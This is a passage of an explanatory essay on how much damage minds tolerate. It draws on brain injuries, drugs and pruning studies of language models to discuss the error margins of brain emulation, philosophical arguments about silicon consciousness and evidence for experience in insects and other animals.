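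Subramanian and colleagues reproduced the effect in five models by removing between one and six weights from each. In a model with 1.28 billion weights, removing two reduced its score on multiple-choice questions from 60.6 to 27.0 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. According to Apple's *The Super Weight*, such a weight creates an unusually strong signal early in the network that persists through the later layers. Removing thousands of other unusual weights, including larger ones, does little harm.

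Artificial neural networks' tolerance for pruning is less impressive than it sounds, because engineers usually remove the smallest weights, which are the least likely to matter. A stroke damages brain tissue regardless of its importance.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for critical artificial neurons in 21 language models. They measured damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text. In one model with 1.1 billion neurons, switching off three raised perplexity from about 10 to 22,000. In three large models, switching off up to 1,000 neurons at random raised it only gradually. A smaller model had four critical neurons. Switching off any three of them raised its perplexity from 18 to at most 25, but switching off all four raised it to 1.6 million. The neurotransmitters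 that keep people awake may back each other up in a similar way.

Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest weights from each of five other models and found no effect, so they doubt that every model has super weights. But Qin and colleagues made one of those models fail by switching off 11 neurons, so looking for the largest weights was probably the wrong way to find its weak point.

General tests can miss serious damage to a particular ability, in language models as in people. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi (2026) pruned GPT-2, an early language model, and tested whether it could still work out which of two people a sentence refers to. After "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to", for example, the next word should be "Mary". One pruned version was right only 17.7 per cent of the time, much worse than guessing.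 Its perplexity, a general measure of how well a model predicts text, on which lower is better, was 75, so it appeared less damaged than another pruned version with a perplexity of 140.

These results show that a network can tolerate heavy losses and still depend completely on a few small parts, but they don't show that human brains are this fragile. Researchers test a pruned model before anything in it can adjust, whereas a brain starts to compensate soon after an injury. People also lose neurons throughout adulthood, and if a mind depended on three or four particular cells, sudden unexplained collapse would probably be much more common.

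### Which patients become evidence

Researchers mostly learn about brain damage from people who live long enough to take part in a study. Parvizi and Damasio report that four of their nine comatose patients developed a dangerously high temperature without an infection and died. Such patients can't show what a brain can do after years of adjustment.

Snider and colleagues also studied only survivors. Their Vietnam veterans came from a registry of 1,131 soldiers who had survived a penetrating head wound. Of these, 520 took part in a long-term study, and 171 had records of whether they had lost consciousness. None of the deeper wounds reached the upper rear brainstem, probably because soldiers with wounds there rarely lived long enough to join the registry.

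Doctors are also more likely to write about a surprising recovery than an ordinary death. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people have the same severe injury, and that 700 die, 280 are left with severe disabilities and 20 recover well. If doctors publish reports on 15 of the good recoveries and 5 of the other cases, three quarters of the published patients will have recovered well, although the true rate is 2 per cent. The case of the Danish designer who lost a hemisphere at 39 is a real example of this selection.

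One well-documented survivor is enough to show that a person can stay conscious after a certain loss, however many others died. But survivors alone can't establish a margin of error, which is a claim about every change up to a certain size, because the people who would disprove it are missing from the sample.

Selection can also make brains seem more fragile than they are, because people like EG, who does well without a left temporal lobe, may never have a scan. The same bias may affect a second result from Crossley and colleagues, who combined 392 scanning studies of 26 brain disorders and found that damage tended to be at hubs. They suggest that hubs may be easier to injure because they use a lot of energy, and that damage there is more likely to cause symptoms. If the second explanation is right, many people may have similar damage outside hubs and never see a doctor about it.

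## What margin of error an artificial mind could have

An engineer who copied a brain might not have to reproduce every molecule. The margin of error depends on the goal, which might be to preserve a particular person, build a human-like mind or produce any conscious mind at all.

### The case for an inexact copy

Ordinary changes in healthy brains support the argument too. Losing a night's sleep, drinking coffee, running a fever and growing ten years older all change a woman's brain, but she stays conscious and recognizably herself. Her neurons are noisy, so they never respond to the same sight in exactly the same way twice. If a copy of her brain differed from the original by less than her brain changes between Monday and Friday, it would be odd for the copy to have no mind, since she has one on both days.

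A reader proposed a standard of this kind in the comments on McLean's online essay *Is the mind a program?* (2024). The reader would accept a simulation "not-more-different than a very sleep-deprived me", and thought such a simulation would probably be feasible and conscious.

Brain development also supports the argument. The human genome has about 3.1 billion pairs of letters. Each pair can take four values, which is 2 bits, so the genome holds about 6.2 billion bits. An adult brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, so the genome has less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each one and can't specify them individually. General rules of growth, experience and chance determine the rest, and the result is nearly always a working mind.

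But the genome does specify proteins, and every cell gets the same instructions. Dravet syndrome is a severe childhood epilepsy, usually with intellectual disability. Most children with it have a fault in one of their two copies of the gene for a single sodium channel. Human minds can vary enormously in their wiring but suffer badly when one kind of channel is in short supply throughout the brain. For an engineer building an artificial mind, setting that channel wrong in every neuron would therefore be a more dangerous mistake than getting details of the wiring wrong.

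The sleep-deprivation standard has the same weakness. A sleepless night changes the brain in particular ways that human ancestors survived many times. A copy would have errors that no living brain has had, and nobody knows how to compare their size with the effects of a sleepless night. The copy might behave like a tired person for an hour and then have a seizure.

### A person, a human-like mind or any conscious mind

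Sandberg and Bostrom call a brain model a "mind emulation" if it is detailed and correct enough to have the experiences of a mind, and a "person emulation" if it emulates one particular mind. A mind could also be conscious without being much like a human one.

Preserving a person should be the hardest of these goals, because a copy needs that person's memories, skills and character, which depend on details that differ between people. Suppose an engineer scanned a woman's brain but mixed up the strengths of the synapses that store her past. The copy might talk, reason and enjoy music but remember nothing of her life. It would have a human-like mind, but it would fail as a copy of her. Advanced Alzheimer's disease suggests that experience can survive even the loss of most of what a human-like mind can do.

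But the margins do not always get wider in this order. A copy that kept every memory but had too much inhibition might be like a patient who never wakes from an anaesthetic. It would contain the information that made up the person, but it would not experience anything.

That second mistake may be easier to repair. If inhibition is too strong everywhere, an engineer can turn it down and try again. Nobody can restore a lost memory by adjusting a general setting, because the information has gone. So a scan could safely omit some details to which minds are very sensitive, provided that they are the same in most people or that engineers can work them out later. It could not omit the details that make one person different from another. (Trying settings on a copy that might be conscious raises an obvious moral problem.)

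Some philosophers would say that no copy preserves the person, however exact. *Whole Brain Emulation: Invasive vs. Non-Invasive Methods* (2014) argues that reconstructing a brain from a record of its structure does not preserve personal identity. On that view, no margin of error is small enough for a scanned copy, because the method itself is wrong. The paper instead recommends research on replacing a living brain in very small steps.

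A poor copy can also look good when judged by its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary did not mention, it would probably invent one. A true emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. Zanichelli and colleagues call the diary model a simulation because it matches some of the person's outputs without reproducing the processes that caused them.

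### Levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which someone might model a brain. From level 4 onward, each level includes what the previous one does and adds finer detail.

| Level | What the model represents | What the cases add |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Mental modules, or brain regions and their links | Functions can move to other regions, so one standard map would not fit everyone |
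| 3 | Average activity in groups of neurons | Groups can often lose scattered neurons, but anaesthesia suggests that timing matters |
| 4 | Single neurons, their pulses and their changing synapses | A simple model of this kind predicts fly feeding fairly well |
| 5 | Ion channels, voltages and neuromodulation | Crab rhythms need suitable combinations of channels; some drug targets have wide margins and others narrow ones |
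| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolic chemicals | Concussion and early Parkinson's disease show tolerance of temporary or partial changes |
| 7 | Amounts of proteins and activity of genes | Lobster neurons can offset extra channels of one type |
| 8–9 | States and positions of groups of proteins inside cells | Very little |
| 10 | Single molecules | Very little |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | One unreplicated experiment on xenon isotopes |

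Most participants at the 2007 workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's report expected a successful emulation to need a level of detail between 4 and 6. The report's estimate for running a human brain in real time is about $10^{18}$ operations a second at level 4, $10^{22}$ at level 5 and $10^{25}$ at level 6. Moving from level 4 to the more detailed level 5 would therefore take about ten thousand times as much computing power, and moving from level 5 to level 6 would take about a thousand times as much again.

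The most dramatic cases help least in choosing a level of detail. A girl with one hemisphere has lost about half her cortex, but her remaining tissue is complete at all eleven levels. Drugs are more useful because they change the chemistry of cells that are still working. Even so, a drug changes only one or a few of the quantities at level 5 or 6, whereas a level 4 model would leave all of them out.

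Zanichelli and colleagues say it is still unresolved which details matter, and they mention gap junctions, particular proteins, neuromodulators and glia (the brain's non-neuronal supporting cells). Recordings of activity could supply some of what a wiring map leaves out, but no one has yet recorded every pulse from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at the same time.

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, fruit flies and young zebrafish. Researchers would record the wiring, molecules and activity of the same individual, then find out which details a model needs to predict what the animal does. This would measure margins of error much more directly than studies of patients can, but only for behaviour and neural activity in a small animal. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave out questions about consciousness and the preservation of personality.

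### Disturbing a process and leaving it out

Evidence that a mind survives a change in some process does not by itself show that a model can leave the process out, though defenders of inexact copies sometimes infer this. Suppose a mind tolerates any change in a detail up to $\varepsilon$, and the detail's normal value is $d_0$. Removing the detail is a change of size $d_0$, so the evidence covers removal only if $\varepsilon$ is at least as large as $d_0$.

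Animals normally tolerate large reductions in dopamine or the serotonin transporter, so only removing each one completely shows which they can do without. People can lose more than two thirds of the dopamine in part of the striatum before they have obvious trouble moving. But in 1995 Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter described mice they had engineered to make no dopamine in the neurons that normally use it. The mice stopped eating and died within about four weeks of birth unless they received levodopa. By contrast, mice with no working serotonin transporter live and breed, though they tend to be more anxious.

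The same caution applies to noise. A computer can estimate pi by picking random points in a square with sides of length 1, finding the fraction that lie within a distance of 1 from one corner, and multiplying that fraction by 4. With 10,000 points, it will usually get an answer between about 3.12 and 3.16. Different random numbers barely change the result, so the program is very robust to changes in its noise. But if every random number is replaced with the average, 0.5, all the points fall at the same place, about 0.71 from the corner, so they are all counted and the estimate is 4.

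A brain might use random variation in a similar way, for example to try different actions while learning. It would then still work with a different pattern of noise, but not with none, so the engineer could replace the original noise with any decent source of random numbers.

A model can leave out a mechanism and keep its effect. Levodopa works although it doesn't reproduce the normal timing of dopamine release, and a mechanical pump can do the heart's job. One reader of McLean's essay suggested that a programmer might replace even a useful biochemical process in the brain with a little extra code. Whether this works depends on how many things the process does.

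### Chemistry with several jobs

Some brain processes have many functions. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that the brain's signalling and metabolism are too intertwined to separate cleanly. One of her examples is ATP, which supplies cells with energy but also carries signals between astrocytes, glial cells that can influence neurons. Outside cells, ATP breaks down into adenosine, which makes neurons less likely to fire and seems to be a main cause of sleepiness. Inside neurons, ATP is the raw material for another messenger, which changes how the cell responds to neurotransmitters.

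So a model made only of neurons and their pulses would never get sleepy, and could not be in the state that McLean's reader used as a standard. An engineer could add a number that rises during the day and falls during sleep. But if ATP and adenosine also act differently in different places, one number won't reproduce all their effects. The engineer would have to add more and more substitutes, which might interact with each other.

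Cao's doubts are about copying all of a brain's functions together. She is agnostic or even optimistic about copying narrow abilities under restricted conditions, and points to artificial networks that imitate some sensory responses within a plausible margin of error. She also quotes a 2018 book review by the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who compares the brain's stable patterns to the spiral shape of a tornado, which lasts while the air moves through it. Chirimuuta argues that living systems keep their functions stable despite constant disturbances, so the important patterns may be visible only at a scale above single cells. Cao agrees that a description at that scale would be desirable but doubts that it would fit physically different systems. Evidence of robustness helps the defender of inexact copies most here, because if a function stays the same while its underlying chemistry keeps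 changing, there is probably some coarser pattern to copy, even if nobody has found it.

In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) objects to the idea of a perfect functional copy in a different material. A process might take a millisecond longer in the copy, or two processes might be slightly less synchronized, and these are differences in what the system does. He thinks it makes sense to ask how functionally similar the copy is, but not whether it is identical.

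The philosopher David Chalmers bases the margin of error on the noise in real neurons. If a real neuron can produce any of a range of outputs, an artificial neuron only needs to stay within that range, because the real one might have produced the same output. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly suggest that a model with errors smaller than the brain's noise would be practically indistinguishable from one way the brain could have behaved.

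But the errors also have to vary randomly from neuron to neuron, as noise does. If every artificial neuron fires slightly too often, each one may stay within its range, but averaging cannot remove an error that they all share. Godfrey-Smith adds that neurons are changed by their own activity, so small differences can build up over time even if each response is acceptable.

His objection works well against perfect copies but less well against imperfect ones. If similarity comes in degrees, a fairly similar system might still have a mind. Godfrey-Smith accepts that the objection does not show that biological details matter, but he gives a separate reason to think they do. He suspects that experience depends on large-scale electrical rhythms as well as signals between particular neurons. In a 2020 experiment he describes, flies saw two objects that flickered at different rates. Rhythms in a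 fly's brain synchronized with the flicker of the object it was attending to. When researchers used a reward circuit to make the smaller object more attractive, the rhythms tended to synchronize with that object's flicker instead.

Ned Block has raised a problem for this idea, using an argument from robustness. Electric lights constantly expose people to flicker. If brain rhythms were so important to consciousness, one might expect the flicker to have obvious effects on experience. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and does not claim to have an answer.

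### Keeping a copy accurate over time

McLean argues that no practical computer program could reproduce a person's conscious experience. The program would have to describe the brain in a way that meets three conditions:

1. It is simple enough to run in real time on a computer that fits on Earth.
2. It is causally closed, which means that it can predict the brain's next state without using details that it leaves out.
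3. It includes everything that determines what the person experiences.

The second condition is the most contentious. Write $x_t$ for the complete physical state of the brain at time $t$, and $A(x_t)$ for the part that the program keeps, such as a list of which neurons are firing. If $I_t$ is the input from the senses, the description is causally closed when some rule $F$ always gives

$$A(x_{t+1}) = F\big(A(x_t),\, I_t\big).$$

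A list of which neurons are firing almost certainly fails this test, because ion channels, ATP, temperature and much else affect which neurons fire next. Adding those details complicates the model, and each depends on further details.

McLean also thinks there was no evolutionary pressure to separate the brain's "software" from its "hardware". People want computers to run the same program on different machines, but a brain only has to run one mind, and specialized hardware uses less energy. However, animals need to keep thinking through fevers, injuries and food shortages. They would do worse if their decisions depended on every small chemical fluctuation, so there was evolutionary pressure to make thought at least partly independent of biological details.

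Several readers pointed out that perfect causal closure is too much to ask. One reader's laptop had a wiring fault that affected its behaviour, but nobody would include the fault in a description of how the computer works. McLean agreed that closure comes in degrees and based his argument on the number of biological processes that *might* matter. If there were 20, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being essential, the chance that at least one was essential would be $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88 per cent. The reader with the sleep-deprivation standard replied that McLean would also have to show that the essential processes took a lot of computing power to simulate.

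Whether missing details ruin a model depends on what happens to its errors. Suppose that leaving something out adds an error of 1 unit at every step, and that the brain's own dynamics multiply any existing error by $a$. After $n$ steps the total is

$$E_n = 1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{n-1}.$$

If $a = 0.9$, the error levels off at 10. If $a = 1$, it reaches 100 after 100 steps and keeps rising. If $a = 1.1$, it is about 138,000 after 100 steps.

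Each of these cases may apply to a different part of a mind. The exact sequence of pulses is probably like the last case, but this hardly matters, because the pulses of two identical brains would also drift apart. Average firing rates are more like the first, since neurons adjust themselves when they become too active or too quiet. Memories are probably closest to the middle case, because nothing corrects a distorted memory.

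A copy with slightly wrong rules for learning might therefore pass every test on its first day but slowly turn into someone else. People also change over the years, so small changes would not mean the copy had failed.

Another reader objected that McLean's argument counts against a perfect replica of one person's mind, not against every conscious emulation. McLean replied that the essay was only about reproducing the *same* experience. The argument is therefore strongest against copying a person exactly, and much weaker against creating a human-like mind or a conscious mind of some other kind.

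### Replacing neurons one at a time

None of this settles whether a copy made of silicon could be conscious even if it worked properly. Chalmers's fading qualia argument of 1996 is meant to show that it could. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) Mogensen sets it out roughly like this:

1. Dave is watching a loud, colourful basketball game. Suppose that Robot has silicon chips in place of neurons and the same detailed functional organization as Dave, but no experience.
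2. Imagine replacing Dave's neurons one by one with chips that do the same jobs, until the result is Robot.
3. Somewhere along the way, Dave's experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. A sudden loss is implausible, because one neuron would make the difference between rich experience and none.
5. If experience fades, someone halfway along, called Joe, sees dull pink where Dave sees bright red. But Joe's chips do the same jobs as Dave's neurons, so Joe says and believes that he sees bright red. It is implausible that a rational person with nothing wrong with him could be so mistaken about his own experience.
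6. So Robot is conscious after all.

The conclusion is that if a system had the same organization, it would have the same experience, which leaves open whether silicon can have that organization. Cao doubts that it can, and Godfrey-Smith expects small differences to accumulate as the replacement goes on.

Mogensen accepts the organization for the sake of argument and looks for an option between steps 4 and 5. Suppose Dave's experience is identical to a certain pattern of brain activity. It is vague how much of a system must be neural tissue for its activity to count as brain activity, just as it is vague how many grains make a heap. Halfway along, there may be no fact about whether Joe has Dave's full, vivid experience or no experience at all. He never has a dim experience, so he is never wrong about how bright the colours look.

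Mogensen compares this to writing a sentence about bright yellow socks with less and less pressure on the pencil. The writing gets fainter, but as long as it is legible, it still describes bright yellow socks.

The reply needs two controversial assumptions. One is that consciousness can have borderline cases, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to believe. The other is holism, the idea that parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a larger conscious whole. If holism is false and an engineer replaces all of Dave's visual neurons first, Joe might be blind but still hear the crowd and insist that he can see.

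Brain lesions seem to count against holism, since people who go blind after damage to the visual cortex can still hear. Mogensen answers that their remaining network is entirely biological and no longer carries visual information. In Joe, silicon still supplies visual information to the whole network, so it is doubtful whether any of the network's activity counts as brain activity. The lesion evidence fits both views. Mogensen regards the reliance on holism as the weakest part of the reply.

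Real patients also give some reason to doubt step 5. People with Anton syndrome are blind because of brain damage but insist they can see, and patient R denied having lost his sense of smell. Chalmers can reply that these people have damaged brains, whereas Joe's functions are all normal. Block thinks this reply assumes what Chalmers has to prove, because it defines "nothing wrong" purely in terms of function.

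In Chalmers's replacement argument, the material changes and the function stays exactly the same, whereas the argument from robustness is based on injuries and drugs, which alter the function but not the material. An imperfect silicon mind would involve both changes, and a mind that can tolerate either one alone might not tolerate them together.

The nearest real example is probably the cochlear implant. A healthy inner ear has about 3,500 inner hair cells, which send most sound information to the brain. The implant bypasses damaged hair cells and stimulates the hearing nerve through about 12 to 22 electrodes. Many users learn to understand speech well, though music often sounds poor. So crude electronics can supply a conscious person with sound. But few people think the experience of hearing happens in the ear, and a living brain still has to learn to use the signal.

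### Every patient has a living brain

The neuroscientist Anil Seth suspects that being alive is part of what makes a brain conscious. In his 2021 book *Being You*, he argues that the brain's most basic job is to keep the body alive by predicting and controlling its state, and that emotion and the sense of self arise from this. Living cells constantly maintain and rebuild themselves, unlike computer chips. Seth does not claim to have proved that a computer could never be conscious.

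Patients cooled deeply for surgery wake with their memories, even though their metabolism almost stopped. This shows that stored memories can survive a pause in the processes of life. Seth can accept this and still hold that experience requires life, because the patients probably have no experiences during the pause. Anaesthesia shows that a living, metabolizing brain can be unconscious, so life is not enough for experience, though it could still be necessary.

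One hypothesis is that a system is conscious if it has the right functional organization. A second is that it needs that organization and must also be made of living cells. Both predict that a person can be conscious with one healthy hemisphere or on an antidepressant, and may not be under deep anaesthesia. If the two hypotheses predict every case equally well, someone who gave the second a 40 per cent chance before reading about these patients should still give it 40 per cent afterwards. Studying more patients would not change this, because they would all have living brains.

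Saad's *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (2024) makes the same point about the search for brain states that accompany experience. Even if researchers found a neural state that occurred in people exactly when they were conscious, that state might always occur alongside a functional state that a machine could share. Silicon might also produce consciousness in a way that no human brain does. Saad suggests asking directly whether the laws of nature allow anything to be conscious without biological states. The answer could be no even if experience depended only partly on biology.

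### AI systems that are not copies of brains

In the argument from robustness, we start with a healthy brain that has a mind and ask how far someone can change it. A language model did not start as a brain, so we have no original against which to measure its errors. It keeps working after engineers remove many of its weights, but that is not evidence for or against its having experiences.

Godfrey-Smith thinks language models on ordinary computers lack the large-scale rhythms of brains and the point of view that comes from sensing and acting. He thinks robots with good senses come closer to having such a point of view, and that a conscious machine would need more brain-like hardware. A functionalist can disagree, but would have to say which functions matter and show that the system performs them.

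Patients can show some of what consciousness does not require. Henry Molaison was conscious without forming lasting memories of events, and people who are completely locked in can apparently be conscious without moving. The lack of either ability is therefore a poor reason to rule out consciousness in a machine, though it is also no reason to think the machine is conscious.

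## What robustness suggests about consciousness in other animals

A bee has about a million neurons and no cortex. If people can stay conscious after losing much of their brain tissue, or with large changes to brain chemistry, a smaller or differently built brain might support experience too. People have argued for this from brain size, brain structure and brain chemistry, and each argument needs different evidence.

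### How many neurons experience needs

Smithsonian Magazine's *Do Insects Have Consciousness?* compares the million or so neurons of an insect with the 86 billion of a human. Counts for other animals vary enormously:

| Animal | Neurons (approximate) | Compared with a human |
|---|---|---|
| Nematode worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | 1/285,000,000 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 1/600,000 |
| Honeybee | 1 million | 1/86,000 |
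| Adult zebrafish | 10 million | 1/8,600 |
| Mouse | 71 million | 1/1,200 |
| Rat | 200 million | 1/430 |
| Octopus | 500 million, mostly in the arms | 1/170 |
| Raven | 2.2 billion | 1/39 |
| Rhesus monkey | 6.4 billion | 1/13 |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 3 |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but about 98 per cent of them are in its cerebellum. The woman in Shandong who grew up without a cerebellum was conscious with perhaps 17 billion neurons, so the total number of neurons is a poor test of whether an animal has experiences when most of them are in the cerebellum. Counting only neurons in the cortex puts humans (16 billion) ahead of elephants (5.6 billion), but one count puts the long-finned pilot whale ahead of both, with about 37 billion. Every insect scores zero on this measure, which is evidence against insect experience only if experience needs a cortex.

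A large number of neurons isn't enough for experience either. Muehlhauser points out that the human gut's nervous system could keep coordinating digestion if its main connection to the brain were cut. He says it has about five times as many neurons as a rat's brain, while other estimates, of 100 to 600 million, imply between half and three times as many. Even so, few people think the gut has experiences of its own.

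A human brain has about 700 million neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum. If children with hydranencephaly have experiences, as Merker argues, and the cerebellum contributes nothing to them, then about 700 million neurons can support experience. That is still more than a rat has in its whole brain, and 700 times as many as a bee has. The human cases make it harder to argue that a rat's brain is too small for consciousness, but they do not show that a bee's million neurons are enough.

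Redundancy might close part of that gap. When neurons share most of their errors, a group of 100 can be almost as accurate as a group of 10,000. Brian Tomasik argues in *Which Computations Do I Care About?* that if a large brain uses many neurons to send a signal that a small brain sends with one, the extra neurons don't matter. But a large brain also uses its neurons to do things that a small one can't, and nobody knows which of those things are necessary for experience.

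The biologist Shelley Adamo (2016), in *Subjective experience in insects*, adds an argument from evolution. If experience required 10,000 extra neurons, they would make up 1 per cent of a bee's brain but only about one in nine million of a person's neurons. Neurons use a lot of energy, so natural selection would be less likely to favour the extra ones in the bee. The argument fails if experience comes from circuits that an insect already uses to decide what to do, because it would then need no extra neurons.

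### Neuron counts and moral weight

Some people use neuron counts for a different purpose, which is to estimate how much an animal's welfare should matter compared with a human's. Counts are easier to measure than feelings, and more neurons might make experience richer or more intense. If an animal has $N$ neurons, the simplest rule gives it a moral weight of

$$w = \frac{N}{86\text{ billion}},$$

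so that about 86,000 bees would matter as much as one person.

Under the same rule, an elephant would count as much as three people, and the woman in Shandong would count only a fifth as much as another person. In 1997 Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Jørgen Gundersen reported that Danish men had an average of 23 billion neurons in the cortex and Danish women had 19 billion, so the rule would also imply that men's pain matters more, which hardly anyone would accept.

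A defender could use the rule only to compare species, as a rough guide when their neuron counts differ by a factor of thousands. But they would still need evidence that more neurons make experience more intense. Patients provide little, since losing a hemisphere does not seem to halve the intensity of their pain.

Even perfect knowledge of the hardware might not settle the matter. Tomasik describes a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom in which someone slides an electrical insulator lengthwise through the wires of an artificial brain, splitting each wire into two that carry on the same computation. Bostrom thinks this matters because there may now be two minds. Others think nothing has changed, because the brain would not notice. Tomasik once proposed that two versions of a person's brain deserve equal moral weight if that person can't tell from the inside which one they are. By 2016 he doubted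 this test, partly because it is unclear what "telling" would mean for a mind that can't speak, move or control its thoughts.

### Barron and Klein's case for insects

In *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016), the neuroscientist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argue that insects have the most basic kind of experience. Their argument has two premises:

1. In vertebrates, midbrain structures that model the moving body in its surroundings are sufficient for experience.
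2. Insect brains have structures that do the same job.

They take the first premise from Merker. For the second, they compare the superior colliculus with the central complex, a structure in the middle of an insect's brain. Jonathan Birch explains in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* that both combine information from several senses, relate it to the animal's position and help direct its movements. An article on the World Economic Forum's website, *Can insects teach us about the origins of consciousness?* (2016), adds that the central complex, like the midbrain, links perception to memory and bodily needs.

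Klein and Barron (2025), in *Phenomenal interface theory*, give a more detailed account, and admit that their earlier work relied on "a loose generalization of Merker's claims". They now think that the central complex works together with the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures that store what an insect has learned:

1. The central complex keeps track of the insect's heading relative to something outside, even if the insect briefly loses sight of it.
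2. When the insect turns, its brain uses a copy of the movement command to predict how the view will shift, and subtracts the prediction. Whatever motion is left over comes from the world or from a gust of wind.
3. The mushroom bodies learn which sights and smells have led to food or harm.
4. Other neurons signal the insect's condition, so that a smell of food attracts a fly only if it is hungry.
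5. The output of the mushroom bodies affects whether the central complex steers the insect towards an object or away from it.

A foraging bee has to weigh several needs at once. Klein and Barron suggest that for each action $a$ in a situation $s$, its brain estimates a list of values instead of a single score, for example

$$Q(s,a) = (q_{\text{food}},\; q_{\text{safety}},\; q_{\text{energy}}).$$

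Suppose a rich flower next to a spider scores $(8, -6, -1)$ and a poor flower scores $(3, 0, -1)$. If the bee added the numbers, it would choose the poor flower, by 2 to 1. But it would choose the flower next to the spider if the nectar were rich enough. A real bee might refuse that flower however much nectar it held, unless the colony was starving, and no fixed weighting of food against safety produces that behaviour.

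To produce such lists, the brain has to put perception, bodily needs and possible movements into a common form, which Klein and Barron call a phenomenal interface. It represents the world "from here" and marks things as good or bad for the animal, which needs no concept of itself. They think experience arises at this stage, before the animal chooses what to do.

Klein and Barron assume that activity in certain structures is sufficient for experience, and then ask what those structures do. They do not claim to have derived experience from computation. They compare their approach to that of the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who worked out how genes are arranged along chromosomes before anyone knew how chromosomes carry heredity. But Morgan could check his maps by breeding more flies. The new theory makes the second premise of the 2016 argument more precise, but it gives no new reason to accept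 the first.

### Replies from critics

Many of the published criticisms concern the first premise. In *Insects*, the philosopher Christopher Hill (2016) argues that most of Merker's evidence shows only that the midbrain is necessary for consciousness. Damage there can cause coma, but cutting a television's power cable also stops the picture, even though the picture does not come from the cable. Only people without a cortex could show that the midbrain is sufficient. Hill thinks the behaviour of children with hydranencephaly is too primitive to be convincing. He compares their expressions to those of babies, which could be unconscious signals that bring help from parents. Most people think babies are conscious, though, so the comparison may weaken his argument.

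In *Insect consciousness*, Klein and Barron (2016) reply that their claim concerns the *capacity* for experience, and that the cortex can still determine much of what a person experiences. This answers some objections better than others. The philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson cited a study by Jaakko Långsjö and colleagues in which people waking from anaesthesia showed some activity in the cortex as well as in deeper regions. Klein and Barron point out that very little of the cortical activity was outside the anterior cingulate, and that damage to the anterior cingulate does not normally end consciousness. Patient R, who lost almost all of his anterior cingulate, is good evidence for their reply.

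Evidence about vision is harder for Klein and Barron to explain. Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021), in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, note that rodents and primates can lose the superior colliculus with only modest effects on sight, whereas people who lose the main visual cortex go blind. In one experiment, monkeys that lost large areas of cortex but kept their visual cortex at first behaved as if blind. They recovered some vision over the following months, but became permanently blind after a larger removal that included more of the frontal lobe. Klein and Barron can say that the monkeys lost visual content and kept the capacity for experience. But if losing any particular kind of experience counts only as losing content, it is hard to say what result would show that the cortex provides the capacity.

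Key and colleagues also dispute the claim that insects have the right circuits. They think experience depends on the brain monitoring its own activity. A signal $S$, perhaps from an injured leg, passes along a pathway that produces a response $R$. Another circuit receives a copy of $S$ and predicts the response:

$$R_1 = f(S).$$

Another circuit uses information from the rest of the brain to predict $R_1$. The brain compares each prediction with what happened and corrects its errors. Key and colleagues conclude that the fruit fly's pathways for harmful stimuli lack the connections needed for this, and that flies therefore can't feel pain.

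They present this as a reason to keep assuming that insects lack experience, and accept that their model may be wrong. One weakness is that they start from the view that human experience arises in the cortex and then look for computations that the cortex performs. They also describe the activity in all these circuits as preconscious, so an animal with these circuits might still feel nothing. Since 2021, researchers have published the wiring of an entire adult fly brain, which allows a more thorough search for the connections.

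A different objection is that the theory counts too many things as conscious. In *Consciousness explained or consciousness redefined?* (2016), Adamo points out that some self-navigating robots would be conscious by Barron and Klein's definition. Holk Cruse and Malte Schilling also compare insects with robots, and question whether insects need a single model of the space around them to navigate. The 2025 theory partly answers this last point, because the common form no longer has to be a simple map, but the robots remain a problem. If the function alone is enough, Klein and Barron should accept that a suitable robot has experiences. If it also has to occur in living tissue, the similarity in function between bees and vertebrates is only part of the case that bees have experiences.

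### What drugs can show about other animals

Immobility under anaesthesia is weak evidence that an animal was having experiences beforehand, because anaesthetics interfere with processes that many living things share. Isoflurane stops fruit flies from moving, much as it does surgical patients, but it also stops rats without a forebrain at nearly the usual dose. In 2018, Ken Yokawa and colleagues reported that ether stops a Venus flytrap, which has no neurons, from closing.

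Painkillers provide better evidence, especially when an animal can choose them. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2022) describes a study in which Robyn Crook injected acetic acid into pygmy octopuses. The octopuses groomed the injured spot, and stopped when Crook gave them lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. They later avoided the chamber where they had been injured and preferred the one where they had received lidocaine. Uninjured octopuses did not develop that preference, so the drug seems to have attracted the injured ones only because it relieved something.

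The grooming alone is weak evidence, because lidocaine blocks nerve signals and would stop a reflex too. The choice of chamber is more informative, because the octopus had to remember the place and treat what happened there as good or bad. Birch cautions that a brain can represent something as bad without feeling it. People will work harder for a larger sum of money even when a picture of the money appears too briefly for them to see consciously.

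Researchers have found similar effects in fish and crustaceans. In 2003 Lynne Sneddon reported that trout with acid in their lips rocked and rubbed their mouths on gravel, and did so less after morphine. In 2014 Pascal Fossat and colleagues reported that crayfish avoided the brightly lit arms of a maze after electric shocks. A drug that treats anxiety in people by strengthening GABA's effects made the crayfish explore the lit arms again. But morphine also weakens reflexes in rats whose spinal cords have been cut, so it can't be doing this by changing what the rat feels. A drug's effect on behaviour shows that the animal has a target for the drug and that the target influences the behaviour. Researchers need further tests to connect the target or the behaviour with experience.

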